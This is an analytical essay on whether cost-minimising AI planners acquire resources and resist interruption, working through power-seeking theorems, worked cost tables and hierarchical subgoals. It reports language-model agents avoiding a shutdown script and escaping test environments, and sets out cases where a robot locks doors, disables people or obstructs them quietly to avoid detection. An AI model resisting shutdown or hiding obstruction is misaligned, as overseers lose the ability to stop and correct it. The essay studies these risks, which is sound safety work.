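*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) assumes less about the world. It uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each state has a reward (a cost with its sign reversed). The paper examines which actions are best for most of the ways rewards could be assigned to states.

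Take a planner that has some money. Spending it now leads permanently to outcome X, while keeping it leaves a choice between Y and Z. There are six ways to assign costs of 0, 1 and 2 to the three outcomes:

| Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | Spend |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Spend |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Keep |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Keep |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | Keep |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Keep |

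Keeping the money is best in four of the six cost assignments. The general proof uses a symmetry. If spending is best under an assignment, swapping the costs of X and Y moves the lowest cost to Y, so keeping becomes best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so keeping is best in at least as many assignments as spending. Keeping is best in strictly more because Z adds further assignments where it is best.

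Turner and colleagues extend this to larger graphs. Suppose the futures open after one action include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent can't reach either set any other way. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards across states favour the action with more futures as favour the other.

They also define a quantity called POWER, which measures how well an agent in a given state could do, on average, across many possible objectives:

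$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions $R$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent can get from state $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because the agent can no longer influence it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

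Suppose $\mathcal D$ draws each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If the agent spends the money, it stays at X and gets X's reward, which averages 1/2. If it keeps the money, it can choose whichever of Y and Z has the higher reward, which averages 2/3. Keeping the money therefore leads to more POWER.

This does not make power-seeking optimal by definition, as a counterexample from Turner and colleagues shows. One state in it gives access to three final states and has a POWER of 3/4. Another gives access to only two of the three and has a POWER of 2/3. For two thirds of random reward functions, the best final state is one of those two, so the best action is to go to the state with less POWER, because going through the other state would be a detour.

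"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves theorems about keeping options open. It only conjectures that agents that discount the future very little would accumulate resources at the expense of others. It also cautions that the theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### Planners that make mistakes

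Real planners don't find optimal plans. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement of optimality with *retargetability*. A decision procedure takes some input, such as a cost, and picks an outcome from set A or set B. It is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement of the input turns every case that favours A into a case that favours B. If $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same input twice, at least $n$ times as many inputs favour B as favour A.

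Very crude procedures meet this condition. One of the paper's examples takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. It has no goals and predicts nothing, yet it picks B for five of the six inputs. Another example is a procedure that chooses its first move in the video game Montezuma's Revenge from five options according to reward. By the paper's count, at least four times as many reward functions favour one of the other four moves as favour moving down. A procedure that moves down whatever the input is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

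LeCun's planners are retargetable by design, because HWM will plan for a new goal when a person gives it a new picture. But they can be retargeted only to outcomes their search can reach. HWM could pursue goals that required holding the cup, but the flat planner could not. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning methods will be more retargetable, and here adding a level made the planner both more useful and more retargetable. FF-JEPA, which learned subgoals for a single task from demonstrations, is closer to the procedure that always moves down.

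In one respect, the theorems apply better to these planners than to most trained AI systems. Turner and Tadepalli note that training a system with a reward does not guarantee that it will pursue that reward. A planner with a fixed cost, however, searches for low values of that cost every time it plans.

### One fixed cost

A planner with a fixed cost uses only one row of the table. If the designers have written the first row, the best plan spends the money, even though four other rows favour keeping it. Turner and colleagues point out that their results hold for individual reward functions as well as for distributions. But for an individual function, the results describe what most of its rearrangements favour, so they don't settle what the function itself favours.

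The vote also gives every rearrangement equal weight, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge, although people are far more likely to write some costs than others. The cost in LeCun's planners is usually a distance between latent states, so two nearly identical scenes will usually get nearly the same cost. Most rearrangements would give those scenes unrelated costs that no designer would write. It would be more relevant to count how many of the goals people are likely to give the planner share a landmark, as with the three words. If 90 out of 100 likely errands need more charge than the battery holds, recharging is a convergent subgoal for that machine, whatever the proportion among all conceivable goals.

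Designers can check the acquisition condition directly for a single cost by starting the planner with different amounts of money, energy or computing power and seeing whether its lowest predicted cost keeps falling as the amount increases. If the cost stops falling at the amount they intend to supply, collecting more would not improve its plan. The check depends on the world model correctly predicting what resources can do, and it covers only the resources that designers think to vary.

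### The dispute over how much power

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow doubts that power is a convergent goal in any worrying sense. As Thorstad and Tarsney describe his paper *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts that superintelligent agents may tend to preserve their options, but argues that taking power away from people might reduce those options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also warns that the thesis becomes trivial if power is defined as the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, since power in that sense is obviously useful.

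Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. In his framework, each position an agent could be in offers a set of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and some more. He considers an agent with random goals, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no set of preferences is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. Such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the probability of that choice is 1.

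Tarsney argues that this affects behaviour, though it may look as trivial as the definition Gallow warned against. On Tarsney's account, an agent that strictly prefers the stronger position will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

The condition is demanding, however. Free money that one can throw away only adds options. Once getting the money takes time or involves risk, each choice offers something that the other does not, and neither set contains the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can cover all such cases and still predict what a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes, and an agent can either rule one out and get the other two with equal probability, or raise one to a probability of 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. The expected costs are:

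| Choice | One disaster (cost 1), two fine outcomes (cost 0) | One success (cost 0), two failures (cost 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 0 | 1/2 |
| Favour one outcome | 1/5 | 2/5 |

An agent whose goal is to avoid a single disaster should rule that outcome out, while one whose goal is to reach a single success should favour that outcome. No single measure of power predicts both decisions. This is less of a problem for a planner with a fixed cost, because its designers can check which case applies.

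Tarsney makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power is nearly the best possible position for achieving any goal, so most agents with a good chance of gaining it would be tempted to try, unless the attempt would require large sacrifices or their prospects were already good without it. He thinks the thesis would predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where none can hope for that much power. He adds that power need not come at other people's expense. For example, if everyone in a group will accept whatever pizza anyone suggests, each person has complete power over the order.

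Thorstad's main objection is about degree. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Most people pursue money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because people care about other things too. The fare example supports him on this point, since the traveller has a use for more money but wants only another $500.

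Thorstad also argues that the result of counting rearrangements depends on how outcomes are divided into states. Turner and colleagues often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent cannot leave. Thorstad replaces it with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland now offers the most futures, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. If we accept that conclusion, we can easily remove the danger by adding a Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same, we can no longer predict behaviour by counting states. The spending example has the same weakness, because splitting X into five trivially different outcomes would make spending the better choice under most rearrangements.

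This objection works against the theorems as forecasts, but it doesn't affect the acquisition condition, which doesn't involve counting states. If having another battery lowers the robot's predicted cost by more than getting it adds, the planner will get one, however the states are divided up.

Thorstad also doubts that future systems will have goals so badly specified that they would accept catastrophe as a side effect. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if it were a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But he grants that rewards could easily be dramatically wrong if people had to formalise and hard-code them as simple instructions. LeCun's intrinsic cost is written by hand and cannot be changed later, so it is closer to the case Thorstad concedes. That cost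 would also have to include, as guardrail terms, the other things that stop most people from robbing banks.

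## When preventing interruption becomes a subgoal

A planner can have all the resources it needs and still fail because somebody stops it halfway. A higher chance of finishing uninterrupted lowers the expected cost, just as more money does for the traveller, and a plan can include steps to raise that chance. Russell's coffee robot is the standard example.

### The coffee argument in numbers

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves Russell's toy problem, which can be restated with costs. Suppose the robot's cost is 1 if the coffee never arrives and 0 if it does. A person will switch the robot off before it delivers the coffee with probability $q$, but the robot can press a button that disables that person. Its expected cost is $q$ if it leaves the person alone and 0 if it presses the button. Pressing is better whenever $q$ is above zero,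 so Russell could say that the result holds for any probability, "however small".

That last part assumes that pressing the button adds nothing to the cost. In the toy problem, pressing it takes no time and carries no risk, and the cost has no term for what happens to the person. If pressing added $d$ to the cost, the robot would press only when $q$ was greater than $d$. Whether a more realistic robot would press the button depends on how large $q$ and $d$ are.

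Suppose a robot has to fetch a parcel from another room. Failure costs 1, each step costs 0.01, and a person will interrupt the errand with probability 0.10. In Plan A, the robot goes straight for the parcel, which takes 10 steps. In Plan B, the robot first uses 2 steps to make interruption impossible, perhaps by locking a door, and then does the same errand.

| Plan | Steps | Cost of steps | Expected cost of failure | Total |
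|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fetch the parcel | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B: lock the door, then fetch the parcel | 12 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |

The planner picks plan B. Let $p$ be the probability of interruption, $F$ the cost of failure, $s$ the cost of a step and $k$ the number of extra steps. Plan B wins when

$$pF>ks,$$

which here means whenever $p$ is above 0.02. This is the acquisition condition again, with safety from interruption as the resource. If $p$ were 0.01, plan A would cost 0.11 and the robot would leave the door alone.

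The threshold falls as the task becomes more important. If failure cost 10 instead of 1, the planner would choose plan B at any probability above 0.002. Designers who raise the cost of failure to make a robot more reliable also make it more likely to obstruct people. If steps cost nothing, the threshold is zero, as in Russell's problem.

The table assumes that nobody interrupts while the robot is locking the door. If the person is equally likely to step in at any of the first ten steps, plan B still carries a fifth of the risk and has a cost of 0.14. Plan B is then better when $p$ is above 0.025. The table also counts all ten steps in plan A's cost even if the person stops it early, which overstates that cost by at most 0.01.

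*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a very similar problem as a test for learning agents. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. The direct route runs through a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent there until the episode ends. The agent can disable the tile by taking a detour to a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) puts the direct route at 8 steps, for a score of 42, and the detour at 12 steps, for a score of 38.

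With the original limit of 100 steps, a frozen agent scores −100. The direct route therefore averages −29, below the detour's 38. The detour would have the higher average score at any chance of interruption above about 2.8%.

Leike and colleagues wanted agents that neither avoid interruption nor seek it. A system that minimises a cost might seek it. If failing the errand added only 0.05 to its cost, the robot would do better to have someone stop it at once than to finish the errand, which would add at least 0.10. If LeCun's robot expected mostly discomfort and its cost stopped counting when it was off, its best plan would be to get somebody to switch it off. Whether a planner resists interruption depends partly on the cost its designers assign to being off.

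### What today's planners lack

A planner will choose something like plan B only if its world model predicts the interruption, its plan extends far enough ahead to include it, its search finds an action that prevents it, and nothing else in the cost outweighs the saving. Today's latent planners clearly meet only the last of these conditions.

These planners have trouble with prediction because existing ones mostly use deterministic predictors, which give one future for each sequence of actions, as Huang (2026) points out in *VJEPA*. Such predictors can't represent a 90% chance of one outcome and a 10% chance of another. Zhang and colleagues trained their predictors on squared error, and the single prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes.

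This can change which plan the planner chooses. Suppose the errand robot has such a predictor and represents a finished errand as 0 and a failed one as 1. With a 10% chance of interruption, it predicts 0.1 for plan A. The squared distance from success is then 0.01, although its true expected value is 0.10. Plan A's cost appears to be 0.11, below plan B's 0.12, so the robot leaves the door unlocked. It would lock the door only if the probability of interruption $p$ were above about 14%, where $p^2$ exceeds 0.02.

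A real latent state has hundreds of numbers instead of one, but the error goes in the same direction, because the squared distance from the goal to the average outcome is never larger than the average squared distance from the goal to the individual outcomes. In this example, a predictor trained on absolute error would go further and predict only the more likely outcome, ignoring interruptions unless they happened more than half the time.

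Huang proposes a world model that predicts a probability distribution over latent states. *From Generation to Simulation*, a survey from August 2026, reports that researchers have verified this approach only in theory and in toy experiments. A planner that sampled futures from an accurate distribution would recover the correct costs, 0.20 and 0.12, and choose plan B. Better handling of uncertainty would help a robot avoid accidents, but it would also restore the incentive to prevent interruption.

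The training data may also leave out what happens after an interruption. Zhang and colleagues take every training clip from within a single episode, so if a recording ends when someone stops the robot, a model trained this way is never trained on what follows. The model's higher levels, which look furthest ahead, also tend to drop whatever is hard to predict. In the four-room task, the wandering dot jumped to a random place about every 35 steps, and the higher levels kept less information about its position. A person who might walk in at any moment is similarly hard to predict. But the dot never affected the robot, whereas the person's location would help predict whether the robot will stop, so training might preserve more information about the person.

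Today's plans are also short. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) and *RoboJEPA* (2026) describe robot planners with fixed-length plans. HWM's plans on the Franka arm covered a few seconds, so they could not have included a person returning ten minutes later.

LeCun's critic may not make up for this, because it learns from recorded costs, and a robot that is off records nothing. The critic could learn that interruptions are bad only if the robot later registered the failed errand, for example after a restart.

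Needing an action that prevents interruption is a smaller obstacle, because an arm that can move a cup could physically push a switch. But the search would use that push only if the model had learned that pushing the switch keeps the arm running.

The cost does little to discourage the planner from preventing interruption, because it has no guardrail terms and no penalty for steps. A detour to obstruct someone adds nothing to the cost as long as the plan still ends at the goal. This is close to Russell's free button.

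The goal picture can act as an accidental safeguard. If it shows a person beside the table, a plan that ends with that person locked out may score worse because its final scene differs from the picture. This works only if the latent state represents the person and the change is still visible at the end.

These planners have not resisted interruption, but this is weak support for LeCun's position because they mostly lack the predictions and foresight they would need to resist it. His programme aims to give planners both.

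### The drive ends, but the door may stay locked

The errand example supports LeCun's reply that the drive ends with the task. Once the parcel has arrived, nothing can lower the cost further, so locking the door would only add 0.02 to it.

But people often want to stop a machine because of something it is doing, and the incentive to prevent interruption is still there while the machine is doing it. The obstruction can also outlast the errand. The planner has no reason to unlock the door afterwards, since that would take extra steps and save nothing. If plan B involved breaking the off switch, the owner could not use it after the errand, even though the robot no longer had any reason to stay on.

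The reply is weaker still when a cost covers many tasks. Suppose it covers ten errands, each with a 1% chance of interruption, and an interruption spoils only the errand in progress. Locking the door would not be worthwhile for one errand, but locking it once for all ten adds 0.02 to the cost and removes an expected 0.10. With $n$ errands, locking is worthwhile when the chance of interruption per errand exceeds $0.02/n$. LeCun's 2022 design resembles the robot with many errands more than the one with a single coffee to fetch.

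LeCun's confidence in 2019 also rested on his view that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because developers trained systems in advance and the systems then acted "with no regards to the objective". He added that there was no good design for a machine that could invent new strategies to meet an objective in the real world. Three years later he proposed one, a planner that consults its cost every time it acts. Russell's argument is about this kind of machine, so LeCun's defence of the systems of 2019 does not apply to it.

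### Retaliation

Zador expected people to retaliate against a robot that disabled them, and perhaps to build other robots for protection. He added that an omnipotent robot would have endless gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Zador's objection is therefore an argument against the robot using violence, but his force field would still prevent interruption.

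We can add retaliation to the errand. Let $r$ be the probability that people respond to the obstruction by stopping the robot anyway. Plan B then costs $0.12+r$, and it still beats plan A as long as $r$ is below 0.08. Suppose the robot has several ways to carry out plan B, each taking two steps:

| What the robot does | Chance that people retaliate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone (plan A) | 0 | 0.20 |
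| Attacks the person | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Locks the door in front of the person | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Locks the door while the person is out | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Zador is right that retaliation makes the planner less likely to attack the person or lock the door in plain view. But the search compares all the options and picks the one people are least likely to notice, so retaliation also gives the planner a reason to obstruct people quietly. This may be a good trade for the person's safety, but it makes the behaviour harder to catch.

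Retaliation also has to fall within the period the planner considers. A planner that looks ten minutes ahead will count an interruption expected within the next minute but not retaliation an hour later. The critic might make up for this if it has learned from earlier cases.

The errand robot also has only one errand to lose. If the chance of interruption is 0.90, plan A costs 1.00, and plan B remains better until $r$ reaches 0.88. The threat of retaliation therefore deters the robot least when people are most likely to interrupt it. If the cost covered many future errands, the robot would have more to lose, but also more to gain from staying on.

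### Other goals in the cost

In the 2019 exchange, the AI researcher Francesca Rossi said it would be odd to build a robot that could kill people without also giving it priorities, so that it could understand that coffee is not worth a human life. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, develops this into a general objection. Self-preservation may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with all of them taken together. For example, an agent might want both to finish its task and to respect people's wishes. We can't infer that it will resist shutdown without knowing its goals and how much weight each one has.

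This is a gap in arguments about agents whose goals nobody knows. For a planner with a fixed cost, however, the designers can look up the terms and their weights. If they add a penalty $w$ for obstructing a person, plan B costs $0.12+w$, and the planner chooses plan A once $w$ is above 0.08. If the chance of interruption rose to 0.50, $w$ would have to be above 0.48. A large enough penalty would make the planner reject plan B at any probability of interruption, though it might still find a third plan that avoids interruption without triggering the penalty.

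Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which shows that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers what would happen if it stayed on will reliably stop people from pressing its shutdown button. Thorstad objects that people can first ask the agent to stop, and that their request is evidence that something may be going badly wrong. An agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes may then prefer to shut down. The off-switch game, in which a machine is uncertain what people want, relies on the same idea. Thorstad compares an agent that shuts down on request to his dog, which would rather eat something it has found but drops it when he asks.

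A request to stop can give a planner with a fixed cost more reason to prevent interruption, because the request can change what the planner predicts but not what the cost penalizes. Suppose a person shouts "stop" because a child is standing in the robot's path. If the cost has a term for hitting people, the shout may raise the predicted cost of moving enough that the robot stops. If the cost has no term for the danger, the shout mainly raises the chance of interruption. When that chance rises from 0.10 to 0.90, the predicted cost of plan A rises from 0.20 to 1.00, while that of plan B, which locks the door, stays at 0.12. A sign that people were about to change the cost could also make locking the door more worthwhile.

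To behave like the dog, the planner would need a cost term that refers to requests. LeCun's proposed guardrail of subservience to humans might be such a term, if designers can write one that works.

Thorstad mainly disputes a much larger claim, that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He points out that such a catastrophe would interfere with many goals, so an agent would often have its own reasons to avoid one. The errand example does not refute this argument, because it shows only that a robot may lock a door. Extending the example to human extinction requires further premises about what the robot can do and what its cost leaves out.

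### Evidence from language-model agents

Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* that AI agents broke out of their closed test environments several times in 2026. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do", and he blamed badly designed test environments. Even if he is right, this is compatible with Russell's argument. The coffee robot also does what its owner asked, and it disables the person because that helps it fetch the coffee. Hinton made much the same point in September when, according to Ma, he warned that AI might take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

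Still, the behavior of agents built on language models is weak evidence about how LeCun's planners would behave. A language model chooses its next action by generating text. It does not have to score possible plans with an explicit cost and select the plan with the lowest cost. If it resists shutdown, it may be pursuing its task, but it may also be imitating something in its training text or misunderstanding its instructions.

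In a shutdown experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown and went on to later problems between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction put shutdown above every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening, eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested.

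Rewording the instructions would affect a planner with a fixed cost only if it changed the planner's predictions, the task it was pursuing or the weights in its cost. The large effect of wording on these models suggests that unclear instructions explain much of their resistance. The models could have followed such instructions without comparing the cost of staying on with the cost of being turned off.

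An agent that appears to accept interruption may also have misunderstood it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four older language models in the off-switch grid that Leike and colleagues designed. They showed each model the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. One model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, came close to the best possible safety score because it didn't avoid the interruption tile. Its written reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. After the tile shut it down, it concluded that it had picked the item up.

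These experiments are more informative about what AI systems can predict. Some of the models predicted a shutdown and found a way around it, so a learned system can acquire both abilities. The experiments don't show how a search for the lowest cost would use these abilities, but we can work that out for the off-switch grid. A planner with an accurate model of the grid and the original rewards would compare 38 with −29 and press the button.

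## What a subgoal loses on its way down

When a hierarchical planner locks a door to protect its errand, only the top level has compared the cost of locking it with the cost of being stopped. The lower levels receive only a state to reach. This can make convergent subgoals more or less dangerous than in a flat planner, depending on what that state leaves out.

### Orders without reasons

Hinton, who expects AI systems to seek survival and control, helped design an early hierarchy of this kind. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) describes a program with several levels of managers that learns by trial and error from rewards. Each manager sets a task for the one below and decides its reward, and only the lowest level acts in the world.

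The program follows two rules. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards the level below for completing its assigned task, whether or not this helped the manager with its own. If the lower level fails, it gets no reward, even if it happens to bring about what the manager needed. Under *information hiding*, a level has no access to the task its manager received or to the choices made below it.

These rules let the lower levels learn to carry out orders well while the higher levels are still giving bad ones. In a 32-by-32 maze, the program at first learned more slowly than a standard one, then much faster, and it did the same after the researchers moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a lower level could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager if it knew the higher task. But giving every level that knowledge would make each level's problem as large as the full task.

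H-JEPA's lower levels plan instead of learning from rewards, but their cost leaves out the higher goal in much the same way. On most tasks it contains only the distance to the subgoal. But near the end of an episode, when the level above has only one step left to plan, Zhang and colleagues skip that level, and the one below aims directly at the final goal.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room and reach a charger. The west exit is 3 steps away, with the charger 12 steps beyond it. The east exit is 5 steps away, with the charger 4 steps beyond it. A lower level given only the subgoal of leaving the room takes the west exit because it is closer, so the trip takes 15 steps instead of 9.

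In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich calls behaviour like this *recursively optimal*, meaning that each level does the best it can on its own subtask, given how the levels below it behave. He accepted the loss because a program can reuse a subtask it has solved "without reference to the context in which it is executed". Designers can avoid the loss where it matters. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that they can add the relevant facts to a subtask, which here would mean telling the lower level where the charger is.

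### Limits that come from the rest of the plan

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* that an instrumental goal comes with limits that a final goal lacks. They imagine someone who cares only about baking a chocolate cake. Once the cake is done, this person doesn't care if the oven melts. But if the cocoa has run out, buying more becomes an instrumental goal, and melting the oven on the way to the shop would defeat the purpose of buying cocoa. The shopper therefore has a reason to protect the oven, the eggs and the milk, even though nobody said to.

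In their second example, a chef bakes the cake to help a restaurant succeed in the long term. The chef doesn't know what the next customers will order, so it makes sense to leave ingredients and clean plates for the other chefs and to put things where others can find them. Wentworth and Lorell think this resembles *corrigibility*, the willingness of an AI system to let people correct it or switch it off. They suggest building a system that has only goals of this limited kind, with no final goal.

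The argument works for a flat planner that predicts the whole plan. A plan that melts the oven before the cake is baked has a high predicted cost, so the search rejects it without needing a rule about ovens. The limit on subgoals comes from comparing each step with the rest of the plan, and a hierarchical planner splits up this comparison. The top level checks the whole plan, but with only a rough prediction of what the shopping trip will do. The lower level chooses how to shop without checking the effect on the cake.

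### At the airport by noon

Suppose a traveller has $500, and the only flight to Paris costs $400. The top-level cost is 1 if the traveller doesn't reach Paris and 0 otherwise. The top level hands down the subgoal "be at the airport by noon", and the level below can choose from three ways of getting there:

| Way to the airport | Price (dollars) | Money left (dollars) | Chance of arriving late | Chance of not reaching Paris |
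|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | 10 | 490 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Taxi | 80 | 420 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Helicopter | 300 | 200 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

A flat planner that plans the whole trip to Paris chooses the taxi. If the lower level of a hierarchical planner minimizes only the chance of arriving late at the airport, it chooses the helicopter. The traveller will probably be at the airport by noon but won't have enough money left for a plane ticket.

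Replanning comes too late to help. At the airport, the top level observes that only $200 is left and makes a new plan, but it can't get the money back.

In LeCun's planners, however, a subgoal is a predicted state, which can hold more information than a short order. If the top level planned on a taxi, the state it passes down may show the traveller at the airport with $420. Suppose the lower level's cost is the chance of arriving late plus the squared difference in money, in thousands of dollars. The helicopter then scores 0.01 + 0.22², or about 0.058, while the taxi scores 0.05 and the train about 0.105. The lower level takes the taxi, so the target state has passed the limit down.

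This protection is fragile because it depends on how the latent state scales money. If differences in money were represented at half that scale, the helicopter would cost only about 0.022 and the planner would choose it. Distance also measures how different two states are, which may have little to do with how much the difference matters. Arriving with $390 instead of $420 would add less than 0.001 to the cost, but the traveller could no longer afford the flight.

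On the other hand, a target state of this kind discourages hoarding. Arriving with $1,000 would add 0.58², or about 0.34, because the distance counts extra money as an error too. If the target doesn't represent money at all, the lower level gains nothing by ending with more of it.

### What the target state keeps

A spending limit reaches the lower level only if the target state represents money. H-JEPA's higher levels mostly dropped fast-changing detail, such as leg pose. They lost little in the two simulated tasks that involved moving objects, where everything changed at similar speeds.

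Money changes slowly, so a higher level might well keep it. But this training favours features that the model can predict, whether or not a later step depends on them. Zhang and colleagues trained on videos of real robots in many different rooms. With prediction alone, the encoder kept the room and discarded the moving robot, and planning failed completely. They fixed this by adding a training term that made the model infer the action between two successive states. Somebody would have to notice that money was missing before making a similar fix for it.

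The lower level compares its own prediction with the target in the higher level's latent space, so the comparison doesn't constrain any detail missing from that space. Designers want this, because the lower level needs to choose its own leg movements. But if the higher level's latent state leaves out money, the lower level can also spend the money meant for the fare.

### Passing down more than a target

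Another solution is to give the lower level some of the higher level's cost. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) describes a system with one manager and one worker. The worker learns to maximise the reward from its environment plus a weighted reward for following the manager's directions.

In the airport example, suppose the lower level adds a fraction $\alpha$ of the top-level cost to its own. The helicopter then costs $0.01+\alpha$ and the taxi $0.05+0.05\alpha$, so an $\alpha$ above about 0.042 is enough to restore the limit and make the lower level choose the taxi.

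To use that share, the lower level would have to predict what happens after it reaches the airport. The worker built by Vezhnevets and colleagues learned such estimates from experience, and LeCun's critic might do the same for a planner. But these estimates would also give the lower level more reason to gather resources or prevent interruption. If it saves the fare because the trip depends on it, it has the same reason to collect more money in case the fare rises, and to get past anyone who might stop the trip. Hiding the higher goal from the lower level removes both the limits and these incentives.

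A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post suggested that a planner could keep internal prices for everything it uses. Here the top level could hand down the airport as a target and a charge for spending money. Any charge between about 0.018 and 0.071 per $100 would make the lower level choose the taxi. At a lower charge it would take the helicopter, and at a higher one the train. The charge would have to apply only to spending, because a matching credit for gaining money would encourage the lower level to collect money. A participant in the discussion doubted that a planner could price effects such as damage to its reputation, because people respond in complicated ways.

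Even if all the limits reached the lower level, they would protect only what the plan still needs. They would stop the traveller from spending the fare, but not from taking a taxi that somebody else had ordered. Max Harms raised this objection to the restaurant example, where the chefs cooperate because they share a final goal. He saw no reason why such a system would respect agents with other final goals.

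Wentworth and Lorell hope that the limits will extend to other people because different goals require many of the same things. If almost everyone needs clean plates and free counter space, a system that avoids interfering with those needs will also avoid interfering with most people. The system must therefore protect those things for everyone's use. A planner with a fixed cost protects them only while its own plan needs them, and may protect scarce ones by keeping them from others. Another commenter argued that the idea fails in law enforcement and war, where one side gains by spoiling the other's plans.

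### Where long-range subgoals arise

Lower levels have little opportunity to benefit from hoarding or obstruction. In the three-level maze planner, the bottom level looked only about a tenth as far ahead as the top level before the planner started over.

Suppose an errand takes 100 steps, each with a 0.001 chance of an interruption that makes the errand fail, and failure costs 1. Locking a door prevents all interruptions but takes 2 extra steps at a cost of 0.01 each. For the top level, locking saves about 0.10 and costs 0.02, so it is worthwhile. A lower level that plans only the next 10 steps, with the same cost of failure, would save about 0.01, so it would not lock the door. It would do so only if the chance of interruption per step were above 0.002, ten times the top level's threshold.

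Even without a penalty for each step, the lower level in H-JEPA has to match the subgoal at a particular moment, so a detour can make it miss. Any resources it gathered on the detour would help only later plans, which its cost doesn't include.

Long-range convergent subgoals should therefore arise mainly at the top level. This would make them easier to look for, because the top-level plan has only a few steps. But the top level can make "door locked" a subgoal, and the level below will then pursue it without any long-range incentive of its own. Someone who examined only the lower level's cost would see the target state but not why it was chosen.

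Lower levels could still cause harm when it soon helps them reach a subgoal. If a person steps into a doorway, pushing past them may let the robot reach its subgoal on time. The top level might have chosen to wait if it predicted that the person would later help with the task, or would stop the robot after being pushed. The lower level can't account for either possibility unless its target state or cost includes it. Giving the lower level a critic could also remove the protection that its short horizon provides.

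An ideal flat planner could search the whole future in full detail. Compared with that ideal, a hierarchical planner keeps long-range incentives mostly at the top level, but its lower levels take less account of side effects. Real flat planners often fail to find even the grasp needed to move a cup. Hierarchy probably increases the risk from convergent subgoals relative to these planners, because it makes long plans feasible.

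### Are instrumental subgoals weaker drives?

To test LeCun's claim in the 2019 Facebook exchange that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives" than hardwired objectives, we can give the strength of a planner's subgoal a number. It is the lowest top-level cost the planner can achieve without the subgoal, minus the lowest cost it can achieve with it. Three earlier examples give very different results:

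| Subgoal | Lowest cost without it | Lowest cost with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping at the charger (cart) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Locking the door (parcel robot) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Getting a third spare battery (over 100 days) | 0.45 | 0.425 | 0.025 |

The costs are in different units, so the savings can't be compared directly across rows. But stopping at the charger removes the cart's entire cost, so the planner will pursue it as strongly as it pursues the delivery. The door and the battery fit LeCun's description better, because a small extra penalty would make the planner drop them.

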